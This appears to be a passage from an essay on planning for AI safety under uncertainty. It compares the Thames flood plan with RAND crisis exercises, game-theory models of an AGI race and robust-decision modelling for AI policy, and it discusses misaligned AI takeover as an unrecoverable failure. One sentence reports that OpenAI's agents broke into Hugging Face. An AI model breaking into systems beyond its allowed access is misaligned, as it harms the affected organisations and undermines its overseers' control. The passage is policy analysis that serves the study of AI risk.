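Someone also has to be able to act on a review. The Environment Agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences, and landowners and other organisations maintain the rest. But in London, a law from 1879 lets the Agency carry out neglected maintenance and charge the owners. No public body has a comparable power to make every leading AI company install a missing safeguard. Even a signpost that everyone can see is of limited use if only competing companies can respond to it and each would prefer the others to go first.

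The last condition, that errors are survivable, holds for only some parts of AI safety. If an evaluation turns out to be useless or a funder backs the wrong project, people can learn from the mistake and try again. Companies can also recover from some serious failures, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But after a misaligned takeover, people would have no chance to correct the plan. Adaptive planning therefore suits research programmes and regulations better than it suits the decision to train or release a model that might be able to take over.

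The Thames plan partly addresses dangers of this kind. Because the flood risk is so serious, the Agency sets its dates by the highest sea-level projection and tests them against other projections. It still adapts, but leans towards acting early. This resembles Sarma and colleagues' advice to base security measures on the shorter plausible timelines. An AI company could still use its median timeline for work that would do little harm if it came late.

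### Rehearsing AI crises

The most sustained attempt to bring these ideas to AI uses people instead of computer simulations. RAND runs two-hour exercises in which participants advise a government during an invented AI crisis. Girven, a member of the team, reported that by October 2025 it had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times. The sessions totaled more than 1,400 player-hours, which works out to about 13 people per session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

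*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes each scenario as both an acute crisis and a signpost on the way to a transformed world. In the scenario it reports on, China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year, while an American company says it has already built AGI and asks the US government for help. Girven writes that, over six runs, participants repeatedly needed a credible way to check such claims, established ways of working with AI companies, quick analysis of threats and the ability to act quickly.

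Later exercises covered quite different dangers. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of a "robot insurgency" exercise. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in a report also titled *Infinite Potential*, describe ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other specialists faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. In the exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers, with 15–20 in each session.

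These exercises can reveal things that a river model can't, such as whether officials know whom to call or would believe a company's claim. They are much less useful for comparing strategies. Nine scenarios are a tiny sample next to 23,508 futures, and playing one of them six times mainly shows how consistently people react to it. Participants also learn what they lack, but not how much having it would reduce the risk. For example, a way to check companies' claims sounds useful in almost any future, but the exercises don't show whether it deserves more money than securing model weights.

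Girven's team plans to draw lessons from all the scenarios together, which would test robustness better than any single report. RAND could go further by asking participants to divide a fixed budget among the same list of measures before and after each exercise. Measures that gained support after very different crises would be good candidates for a robust plan, while those that gained support after only one would belong in a strategy for that scenario.

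### Models of AI policy

Computer modelling has made less progress. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race to AGI, working through a series of games to find the players' most likely actions and pay-offs in each. Once the games include accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment, cooperation to limit the spread of AGI can become worthwhile for the competitors. This helps show what would have to be true for a deal to hold, but the paper doesn't test a list of safety strategies against thousands of futures.

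The second half of the RAND chapter on the Colorado describes a closer precedent, from climate policy. Molina-Perez (2016) examined how an international fund could help countries replace fossil fuels. Nobody could predict how clean technology would develop, so the study used a fairly simple, purpose-built model of invention, imitation and energy prices. It combined 12 versions of the climate with 300 sets of assumptions about technology, and tested seven policies in the resulting 3,600 futures.

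No policy was robust in all of the futures. In most of the groups of futures where developing countries had trouble adopting clean technology from abroad, no policy could meet the climate target at an acceptable cost. Molina-Perez therefore designed rules for moving from separate carbon taxes in each region to increasingly ambitious international policies. The study shows that the method can handle uncertain technology, but because it was an academic demonstration, it doesn't show that governments would follow the results.

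An AI version could compare a verified slowdown, domestic regulation and a programme of evaluation and security across different takeoff speeds and levels of alignment difficulty. Its most useful result might be a description of the futures in which all three fail, because researchers would then know where they need a new idea.

Supporters of these methods have proposed models like this for AI governance, including software that would generate tens of thousands of futures for research institutes to test their policies on. Nobody seems to have used one to compare real AI safety strategies yet. One difficulty is that governments and companies may keep the relevant signposts secret until there is hardly any time left to respond. Another would arise if one model became so successful that all the institutes planned with it, because they would probably overlook the same shocks. At present, one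 institute may happen to have prepared for a shock that the others overlooked.
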